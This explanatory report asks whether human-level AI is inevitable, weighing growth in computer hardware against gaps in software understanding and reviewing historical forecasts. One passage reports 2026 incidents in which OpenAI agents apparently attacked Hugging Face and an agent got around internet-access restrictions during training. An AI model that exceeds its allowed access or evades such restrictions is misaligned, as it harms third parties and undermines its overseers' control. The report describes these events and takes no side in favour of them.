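# Is strong AI only a matter of time? Hardware growth and software understanding in the history of artificial intelligence

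## What "strong AI" means and what the question asks

In a long argument about artificial intelligence (AI), one side holds that machines as intelligent as people will arrive because computers keep getting faster. The other side answers that the obstacle is software, not speed, because nobody knows what program a fast enough computer should run.

Two researchers who both worked at Stanford University disagreed about whether hardware or software was the obstacle. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that the machines of his day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at the things people are specially wired for, such as seeing. "With enough power anything will fly," he added. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, thought that the computers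 of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He was referring to the computers of about 1977, the same generation that Moravec had called too slow.

### Two meanings of the term

The philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind.

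Searle attacked this second view with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Searle supposes that the man's answers eventually become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

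In its later meaning, used by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and other writers on the future of technology, "strong AI" is machine intelligence that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. It is also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. McCarthy described the field's ultimate aim similarly, as programs that can "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". This report uses "strong AI" in the later sense, for a machine with general intellectual ability at human level, and identifies Searle's meaning by his name.

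A machine can fit one meaning of "strong AI" and not the other. Searle discussed a program by Roger Schank of Yale University that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it. Some enthusiasts held that such a program literally understood the story. That would make it strong AI in Searle's sense, though answering questions about restaurants is far from general ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses "weak AI" for the claim that machines may act intelligently and "strong AI" for the further claim that their intelligence is real. A machine that outdid people at every task could therefore still count as weak AI.

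If Searle is right, faster computers bring us no closer to strong AI in his sense, because speeding up a program that does not understand will not make it understand. He pointed out that the same program could even be run on water pipes. Speed does matter for ability, since a correct answer that takes a thousand years to compute is useless. Searle also thought it obvious that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and he left it to experiment whether a different chemistry would work.

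The word "general" is harder to define. McCarthy observed in 2007 that programs might have abilities that children normally develop only in their teens but lack some that two-year-olds have. Two people can agree on everything such a machine does and still disagree about whether it is strong AI, because it has no single level of ability.

### Hardware, software and software understanding

Hardware is the machine, including its speed, storage and cost. Software is the program it runs. Chess illustrates the role of each.

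Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that a chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches. A single move by one player is a "ply". If each player has b possible moves at every turn, looking d plies ahead leads to b^d positions. With ten possible moves, four plies give 10^4, or 10,000 positions, and six plies give 10^6, or a million. The rules for searching and scoring are software, while the number of positions the machine examines per second depends heavily on hardware.

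Either one can improve the play. In this example, a machine ten times as fast can look one ply further in the same time. A better program can achieve a similar gain on the same machine. One well-known rule lets the program stop examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. If rules of this kind discard half the moves at every ply, the six-ply search shrinks from 10^6 positions to 5^6, or 15,625. This speeds up the search as much as a machine 64 times as fast would, less the time spent applying the rules.

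Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in May 1997, relied heavily on speed. Its 480 specialised processors examined about 200 million positions a second, while *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) cites an estimate of five a second for Kasparov. McCarthy wrote that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He argued that if a computer needs vastly more computation than a person to do the same job, its designers do not know how to do the job efficiently. But Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that early programs imitated the way people think about chess, until a program of the late 1970s showed that engineering for speed might be more fruitful.

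Later chess programs support part of McCarthy's complaint. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an analysis from August 2020, concluded that the modern program Stockfish would play at Deep Blue's level on a personal computer from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, makes clear that the 1994 figure is an estimate. It also puts Stockfish 8 at a rating of about 3,000 with no more computing power than a personal computer had in 1997. The highest rating any human player has reached is 2,882, although ratings for people and programs come from different pools of games and are only roughly comparable. If the estimate is right, hardware good enough to beat Kasparov was on sale three years before the match, but people lacked the program. Stockfish's programmers used far faster machines, however, so the result does not show that anyone could have found the program with the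 computers of 1994.

Software understanding means knowing what program, learning method or design would produce intelligence. In chess, the rules provide a good part of this knowledge because they define a legal move and a win. General intelligence has no comparable rules, and McCarthy conceded that researchers could not yet say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

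People can have software understanding of a task without being able to write out the skill. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to score chess positions by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its designers needed a learning method that worked, but they did not need to know how to judge a chess position.

### Moore's law and the units of computing

The belief that computers will keep getting faster usually rests on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noted that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that manufacturers could fit on a given area of chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling would take two years from then on. People have since used "Moore's law" to mean several different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*,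 complained that the law's exact meaning was unclear. He stated it as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, and suggested that the most useful version would concern computing power per dollar, adjusted for inflation. That looser version matters most for AI, since researchers care more about how much computing power their budget will buy than about transistor density.

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years, so the choice of doubling time makes a large difference. Over ten years, the growth factor is about 1,000 for a doubling time of one year, about 100 for eighteen months and 32 for two years. Moore's law is an observed trend, not a law of physics, and Bostrom doubted that it could support forecasts more than about fifteen years ahead.

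AI progress may require this kind of growth. Thompson and colleagues found that, among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating. Each further gain of that size takes another tenfold increase, so steady improvement by this route requires computing power to grow exponentially. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) made the broader claim that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. If that held all the way up to human ability, Moore's law could be used to predict when strong AI will arrive.

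Older writings measure speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. More recent work counts in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures an amount of computing, while FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day of 86,400 seconds performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a model means automatically adjusting a program using large quantities of data. Researchers measure training by the total number of operations it takes, which they call the "training compute".

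MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because not every instruction is an arithmetic operation and some instructions perform several. This hardly matters for rough comparisons. Bostrom put the speed of the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, or 1.5 million MIPS if each operation counts as one instruction. Memory matters too, but he noted that it had stayed roughly proportional to speed throughout the history of computers, at about one byte for each operation per second. That is one reason comparisons between computers and brains tend to look at speed alone.

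### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, depending on those signals, sends out its own. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Bostrom estimates that the human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, or about 5 × 10^14 synapses in total. In 1976, Moravec put the number of neurons in a bee at about a million.

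A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. On the hardware side of the argument, people use the counts of neurons and synapses to estimate how fast a computer must be to equal a brain. The connectome itself matters to the software side, because a map of a brain might let people copy how it does things that nobody knows how to program.

### Possible, certain or soon

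People who say that strong AI is "only a matter of time" may mean that it is possible, that it will happen, or that it will happen soon. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

People usually argue that strong AI is possible because brains exist. Searle wrote of machines that think, "We are precisely such machines." Moravec compared the case with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. But the brain proves only that some physical arrangement can be intelligent, and a digital computer is a different arrangement. McCarthy connected the two by writing that computers can be programmed to simulate any kind of machine. A computer could then match the brain's abilities if the brain is a machine in the relevant sense and the simulation runs fast enough to be useful.

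The claim that strong AI will happen is a prediction about people as well as physics, because someone has to keep paying for the research and someone has to find the program or the learning method. Bostrom made a similar point about computing power alone. He argued that studies of what is physically feasible show at best what will happen if people want it to, and do not show when. A prediction without a date is also hard to test, because even seven hundred years of failure would be compatible with it.

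A claim that strong AI is coming soon needs a date, and people usually get that date from hardware because it has a trend they can extend. But strong AI will arrive in the year computers reach the speed of a brain only if the software is ready by then. Bostrom estimated when the hardware would arrive but treated software as a separate requirement. The hardware argument adds the premise that AI failed in its early decades because computers were too weak, and that it will succeed once they are powerful enough. The main dispute is over whether that premise is true.

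Moravec accepted all three claims. In 1976 he thought that the gap in speed could be closed in ten years and that machines might equal people within the next decade. McCarthy accepted the first two. He expected that a machine able to learn as a child does would eventually work, but he reported that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so he held that nobody could predict the date. In 1987 he had estimated the wait at between 5 and 500 years. The confident forecasts of the field's first decades claimed that strong AI would arrive soon, and their failure does not settle whether it is possible or will one day arrive.

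## The argument that strong AI must arrive sooner or later

The case for inevitability does not need a forecast of computer speeds. It has four premises:

1. Brains are physical systems.
2. A computer could do what a brain does.
3. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding.
4. Research will continue, because people want what it produces.

The conclusion is that strong AI will arrive sooner or later. The first two premises imply that it is possible, the third suggests that finding it is not hopelessly difficult, and the fourth suggests that people will keep looking.

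In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued more guardedly that human-level AI will exist "before long, absent defeaters". By "before long" he meant within centuries. A defeater is anything, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention, that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Inability does not count as a defeater, because the claim would then be only that AI will arrive unless something prevents it.

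Chalmers therefore made two claims. The first is that people will acquire the ability to build human-level AI. The second is that people will use an ability they have if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Even so, he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at only somewhere above one half.

### Whether a computer could do what a brain does

Chalmers supports the first two premises with his emulation argument. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as the brain does. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and every organ of the body appears to be one. He thinks emulation is achievable because computers can simulate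 physical processes as closely as anyone likes, even at the smallest scale.

A critic could deny that the brain is a machine by arguing that a nonphysical mind acts on it in ways nobody can copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical, but he found little evidence for such a strong form of it. Even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, he saw little reason to think a computer could not emulate its role. He did not consider the matter entirely settled, because people know so little about the brain and consciousness.

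Other critics have argued that minds can do things no program can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas based his argument on Gödel's theorem, under which any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas thought people could see the truth of statements that a given machine could not prove. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be an ordinary computer, or a computer at all, so if the brain uses an unusual physical process, engineers could build a device that uses it too.

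This reply preserves the conclusion but weakens its connection to hardware. If thinking requires a process that no program can reproduce, improving conventional chips at the pace of Moore's law does not bring strong AI closer. The hardware argument therefore needs the second premise as it stands, in which a computer does the thinking. Bostrom assumed this in his 1998 paper. He thought it implausible that quantum effects play a part in high-level thinking and left the controversy aside.

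Chalmers measured intelligence only by behaviour, which let him set aside Searle's objection that an emulation might have no mind. A more practical difficulty is that a simulation that is possible in principle could still need more computing power than anyone will ever own, and the emulation argument alone cannot rule this out.

### What the evolution of intelligence shows

Chalmers's second argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means. Engineers have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. Moravec's comparison with flight is an older version of this argument. Chalmers recognised that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to duplicate, but he thought the argument still made at least a prima facie case.

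The possibility that evolution produced intelligence by luck is a serious problem for this argument. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare two possibilities. In one, workable designs for intelligence are plentiful, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In the other, only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every intelligent species would observe that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from places where there is someone to collect it.

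The selection effect undermines the inference that, because evolution produced intelligence, it cannot be very hard to produce. The argument for inevitability depends on that inference. One success is still enough to show that intelligence is possible.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten and wonders how the coin landed.

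Under the "self-sampling assumption", she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the observers of her kind. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails, only one person in a hundred is. Heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. Under the "self-indication assumption", her existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Since tails creates a hundred times as many people, she should have considered it a hundred times as likely as heads before she learned her room number. The two factors cancel, leaving even odds.

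Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there should be vastly more observers like us than if it evolves on one in 10^1000, and our existence favours the first possibility by roughly the ratio of those two numbers of observers. But the assumption also has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who starts with even a small probability that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the mere fact that humans evolved has no bearing on how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so the evidence has to come from the details of evolutionary history.

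Some of those details favour the argument. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on branches separate from ours. Human observers were bound to find that intelligence had evolved in their own ancestry, but not that it had evolved in octopuses, so these cases are evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals.

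They provide less evidence about what came before and after. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, and no other living species has reached the human level. An octopus brain may also work in a way that evolution could not easily have extended to human abilities, just as the methods of a chess program do not extend to most other tasks.

The timing of intelligence on Earth gives a further clue to how many improbable steps it required. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the expanding Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Suppose there are n such steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet's whole habitable period T. Among the planets that complete all the steps within T, the chance of finishing by time t is about (t/T)^n. For Earth, t/T is roughly 0.8. With seven steps, about 0.8^7, or 21%, of these planets would have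 produced intelligence as early as Earth did, which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. With a hundred steps, the figure would be about two in ten billion.

A long chain of improbable steps therefore fits the record badly. But the model limits only the number of such steps, not their difficulty, so a few could still have been almost arbitrarily unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary evidence offers perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption, and that selection effects do not severely weaken the argument.

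Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers still have to match what evolution did, and they could try to do so by rerunning it on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any one time have about 10^25 neurons in total. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a very simple model, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running a billion times faster than real time. Multiplying these gives 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s, which lies within their range of 10^31 to 10^44. The most powerful supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. At the rate of growth they cite, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, closing this gap of 21 factors of ten would take about 140 years.

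Engineers could avoid much of this effort, because natural selection also works on immune systems and many other traits that a machine does not need. The reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing between them. Without a better estimate, the argument depends on human inventiveness finding a shortcut. They point out that the evolutionary record cannot provide evidence that it will. Anyone already confident enough in human inventiveness would not need the evolution argument.

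### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

A machine that learns from examples would not have to repeat evolution. But van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning human-like cognition from data is computationally intractable. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They argue that, as situations become more complex, the time and data needed to learn human behaviour grow so fast that no real project could supply them.

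Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw error-free examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

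Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 4 out of 16 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and the program only has to beat 25% by the margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, but the chance of success must not shrink faster than this limit allows.

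The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle in which someone draws labelled examples from an unknown source. The puzzle guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that deciding which is true is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe, without proof, that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could feed it the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, the first possibility would be true; if not, the second would be. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts the belief that NP-hard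 problems have no fast solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They also reject claims that human-level AI is inevitable in the foreseeable future.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle's examples, which can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists already knew that some efficiently computable patterns are unlearnable. The theorem does not show that human behaviour is one of these patterns, and human behaviour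 is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

To show that the proof must be wrong somewhere, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with labels for the photographs in the ImageNet collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet machines learned to do it years ago. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. A method whose biases suit its data can succeed even though no method succeeds on all data.

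Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as published. It does not show that human-like behaviour can be learned, as he acknowledges, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. It would also apply only to learning from examples of behaviour, while someone copying a brain would have information about its internal structure.

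Van Rooij and colleagues also argue, independently of their theorem, that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a procedure that will find the object in a realistic amount of time. This is a fair demand of someone who promises strong AI soon. But a search can be bound to succeed eventually without such a procedure, if each year brings a new chance of success and those chances do not shrink too quickly.

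### What "a matter of time" requires

Let h(t) be the chance per year that strong AI arrives at time t, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that it does not arrive during a short interval dt is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together from now until year T gives the probability of no arrival, exp(−∫h dt). The probability of arrival by then is therefore

P(arrival by T) = 1 − exp(−∫h dt),

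where the integral runs from 0 to T.

If h stays at 2% a year, the integral reaches 1 after 50 years, and the probability that strong AI has arrived by then is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. The probability keeps rising towards certainty after that, so in this case strong AI is only a matter of time.

Now suppose that h starts at 2% but halves every 20 years, perhaps because researchers use up the easier ideas or lose their funding. The integral of h over the entire future is 0.02 × 20/ln 2, or about 0.58. The probability that strong AI ever arrives is therefore 1 − e^(−0.58), or about 44%, so it would probably never arrive even though it would have some chance of arriving every year.

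A declining chance does not always have this effect. If h is 1/(50 + t), it also starts at 2% and falls to 1% after 50 years, but the probability of arrival by year T is T/(50 + T), which tends to 1. The probability tends to 1 whenever the integral of h grows without limit, and only then.

| Years from now | h stays at 2% | h = 1/(50 + t) | h starts at 2% and halves every 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
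| 50 | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| 100 | 86% | 67% | 43% |
| 200 | 98% | 80% | 44% |
| No time limit | 100% | 100% | 44% |

These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured h. The first two premises imply only that h can be above zero. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that strong AI is impossible should never put the probability of its arrival above 90%, however distant the date. The evolution argument is relevant to how large h might be, and continued research is relevant to whether h falls over time. Faster computers raise h only to the extent that slow computers are limiting researchers.

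Chalmers's defeaters can also cap the probability of strong AI, even when h is constant. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of strong AI and a 0.5% chance of a disaster that permanently ends research. The probability that strong AI comes first is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, even with unlimited time.

### Demand and the choice to stop

The fourth premise is that people will keep trying. Bostrom was fairly confident that people would choose to build superintelligence, meaning machines much smarter than the best human minds, if they could. Each improvement along the way is profitable, so competing companies have a reason to make the next one, and armed forces have their own reasons. He also saw no natural point on the path at which opponents could plausibly tell everyone to stop.

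Bostrom expected that resistance might become strong as AI approached the human level, when people could begin to fear for humanity's supremacy or survival. But he thought a ban might still fail, because some people would not mind machines gradually replacing humans, and others would want the profits or the power badly enough to stop one from being agreed or enforced. His argument was about what people would do once they could build such machines, and it set no firm date for when they could. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

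Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to human-level AI were motivational. People might not want to build it, or might prevent others from building it, but he doubted that anyone could prevent it indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build human-level AI first.

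Events in 2026 gave evidence for both views. In July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI responded by pausing other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). That same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation.

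Others refused to slow down. The Associated Press reported the American president's position in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Anthropic itself had weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that under the new policy, adopted that month, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Bostrom had described this competitive pressure, and the officers at West Point had reasoned in much the same way about rival countries.

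People who call strong AI inevitable can be accused of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. The pauses count against that view, because companies stopped work they could have continued. Bostrom and Chalmers were not determinists in this sense, since both held that the outcome depends on what people want.

But the pauses were far too short to change the long-run probability much. With h at 2% a year, a two-week worldwide halt would reduce the integral by less than 0.001, and OpenAI's pause did not bind its competitors. Even a ten-year worldwide halt would only lower the probability of arrival within 50 years from 63% to 55%. Once research resumed at the old rate, the probability would again rise towards certainty. People can therefore delay strong AI fairly easily, but to prevent it, everyone able to build it would have to keep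 refusing to do so.

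## Early predictions of human-level machines and what they rested on

Anyone who predicts strong AI from the growth of computing power has to explain why so many earlier predictions failed. One explanation is that the early forecasters looked only at software. Programs had begun to prove theorems and play board games, so people expected human-level machines to follow soon and never asked whether their computers were powerful enough. If this is true, those failures do not count against forecasts based on hardware.

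Most forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s based their confidence on programs, but some of them had considered the hardware and thought it good enough. The few people known to have published dates for human-level machines in the 1970s and 1980s based them on the growth of computing power.

### Turing's estimate of memory, speed and programming

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is the machine. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises Turing's forecast as a pass rate of 30% by 2000.

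Turing (1950) thought the problem was "mainly one of programming", but he also estimated what hardware the imitation game would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the low end and believed that people use only a very small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, about 125 megabytes. A memory of 10^7 bits was already practicable, so he was counting on at most a hundredfold increase. He thought speed probably did not need to increase at all, because the computer parts analogous to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times as fast.

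He estimated the programming work in the same way. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 × 10^9 digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), roughly enough to fill the memory if they discarded nothing.

Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change that might fix it. He had taught one such machine a few things himself, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

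Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his forecast, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century. By then a cheap compact disc held more than five times the storage he had allowed, and processors were far faster than those of 1950, but no program could play the imitation game as well as he had predicted. Turing had certainly considered hardware, but either he had badly underestimated how much was needed or the programming was harder than he thought.

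Five years later, four researchers proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted ten people to spend two months working on how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

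Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out how small computers were at the time. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory. Turing's prediction had assumed more than 13,000 times as much. Expecting AI from a machine like the 701 meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues consider this assumption neither obviously wrong nor obviously right by the standards of 1955. They add that the organisers had good reason for confidence, since several had long experience of turning complicated problems into working models.

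### Simon's forecasts of 1957 and 1960

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it the next year. It contained four predictions for the following ten years:

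- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about computer programs.

Simon also claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they would be able to handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future". He gave no date for this prediction, the only one of the five about strong AI.

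Extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon and Newell were confident because they believed researchers now had the elements of a theory of how people solve ill-structured problems, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. They distinguished these from well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. People solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing.

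Their main evidence was a program they had written with J. C. Shaw to search for proofs of theorems. Other programs learned to tell two letters of the alphabet apart, played a fair game of checkers, composed music and designed small electric motors. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". He thought existing hardware was sufficient, saying that "any large high-speed computer" could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning.

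The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to Simon and Newell's predictions in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which opens with mock advice to aspiring prophets: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) responded to charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late and on a far more powerful machine than any available in 1957.

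In 1960 Simon made a bolder forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this sentence alone. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quoted the passage around it, in which Simon discussed which jobs people would still hold in 1980. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work that involves rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

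Given this context, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level intelligence. But comparative advantage does not require people to be better than machines at anything. Suppose a machine can do the clerical work of ten people or the digging of two. Its owner gains most by using it for clerical work and hiring people to dig, even though it is better at both jobs. The full passage therefore shows that Simon did not expect people to run out of work, but it does not narrow his claim about what machines would be able to do.

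### Minsky, Good and the size of the machine

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote, more definitely, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He pointed to machines that played games and learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematical problems and dealt with expressions in ordinary language.

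At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky remarked that the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had in 1958 or 1959. Since the computer was the same model, the improvement had to come mainly from better programs. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone of the 2010s is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

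The main speaker at that discussion was John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, who was sceptical about thinking machines. McCarthy, an AI researcher, appealed to better computers, telling Pierce that his picture was static because it took computers as they were at the time. Pierce was not persuaded and asked Minsky how long everyone would have to wait.

The mathematician I. J. Good published a series of forecasts, which makes it possible to see how his date moved:

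| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that people could educate and ask to design a better one | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual activities | More probably than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

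In 1962 Good reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only the last million. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal handicapped by its small brain. After that, engineers could probably get to a human baby by spending many times as much, and to a baby Newton by spending a little more. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion.

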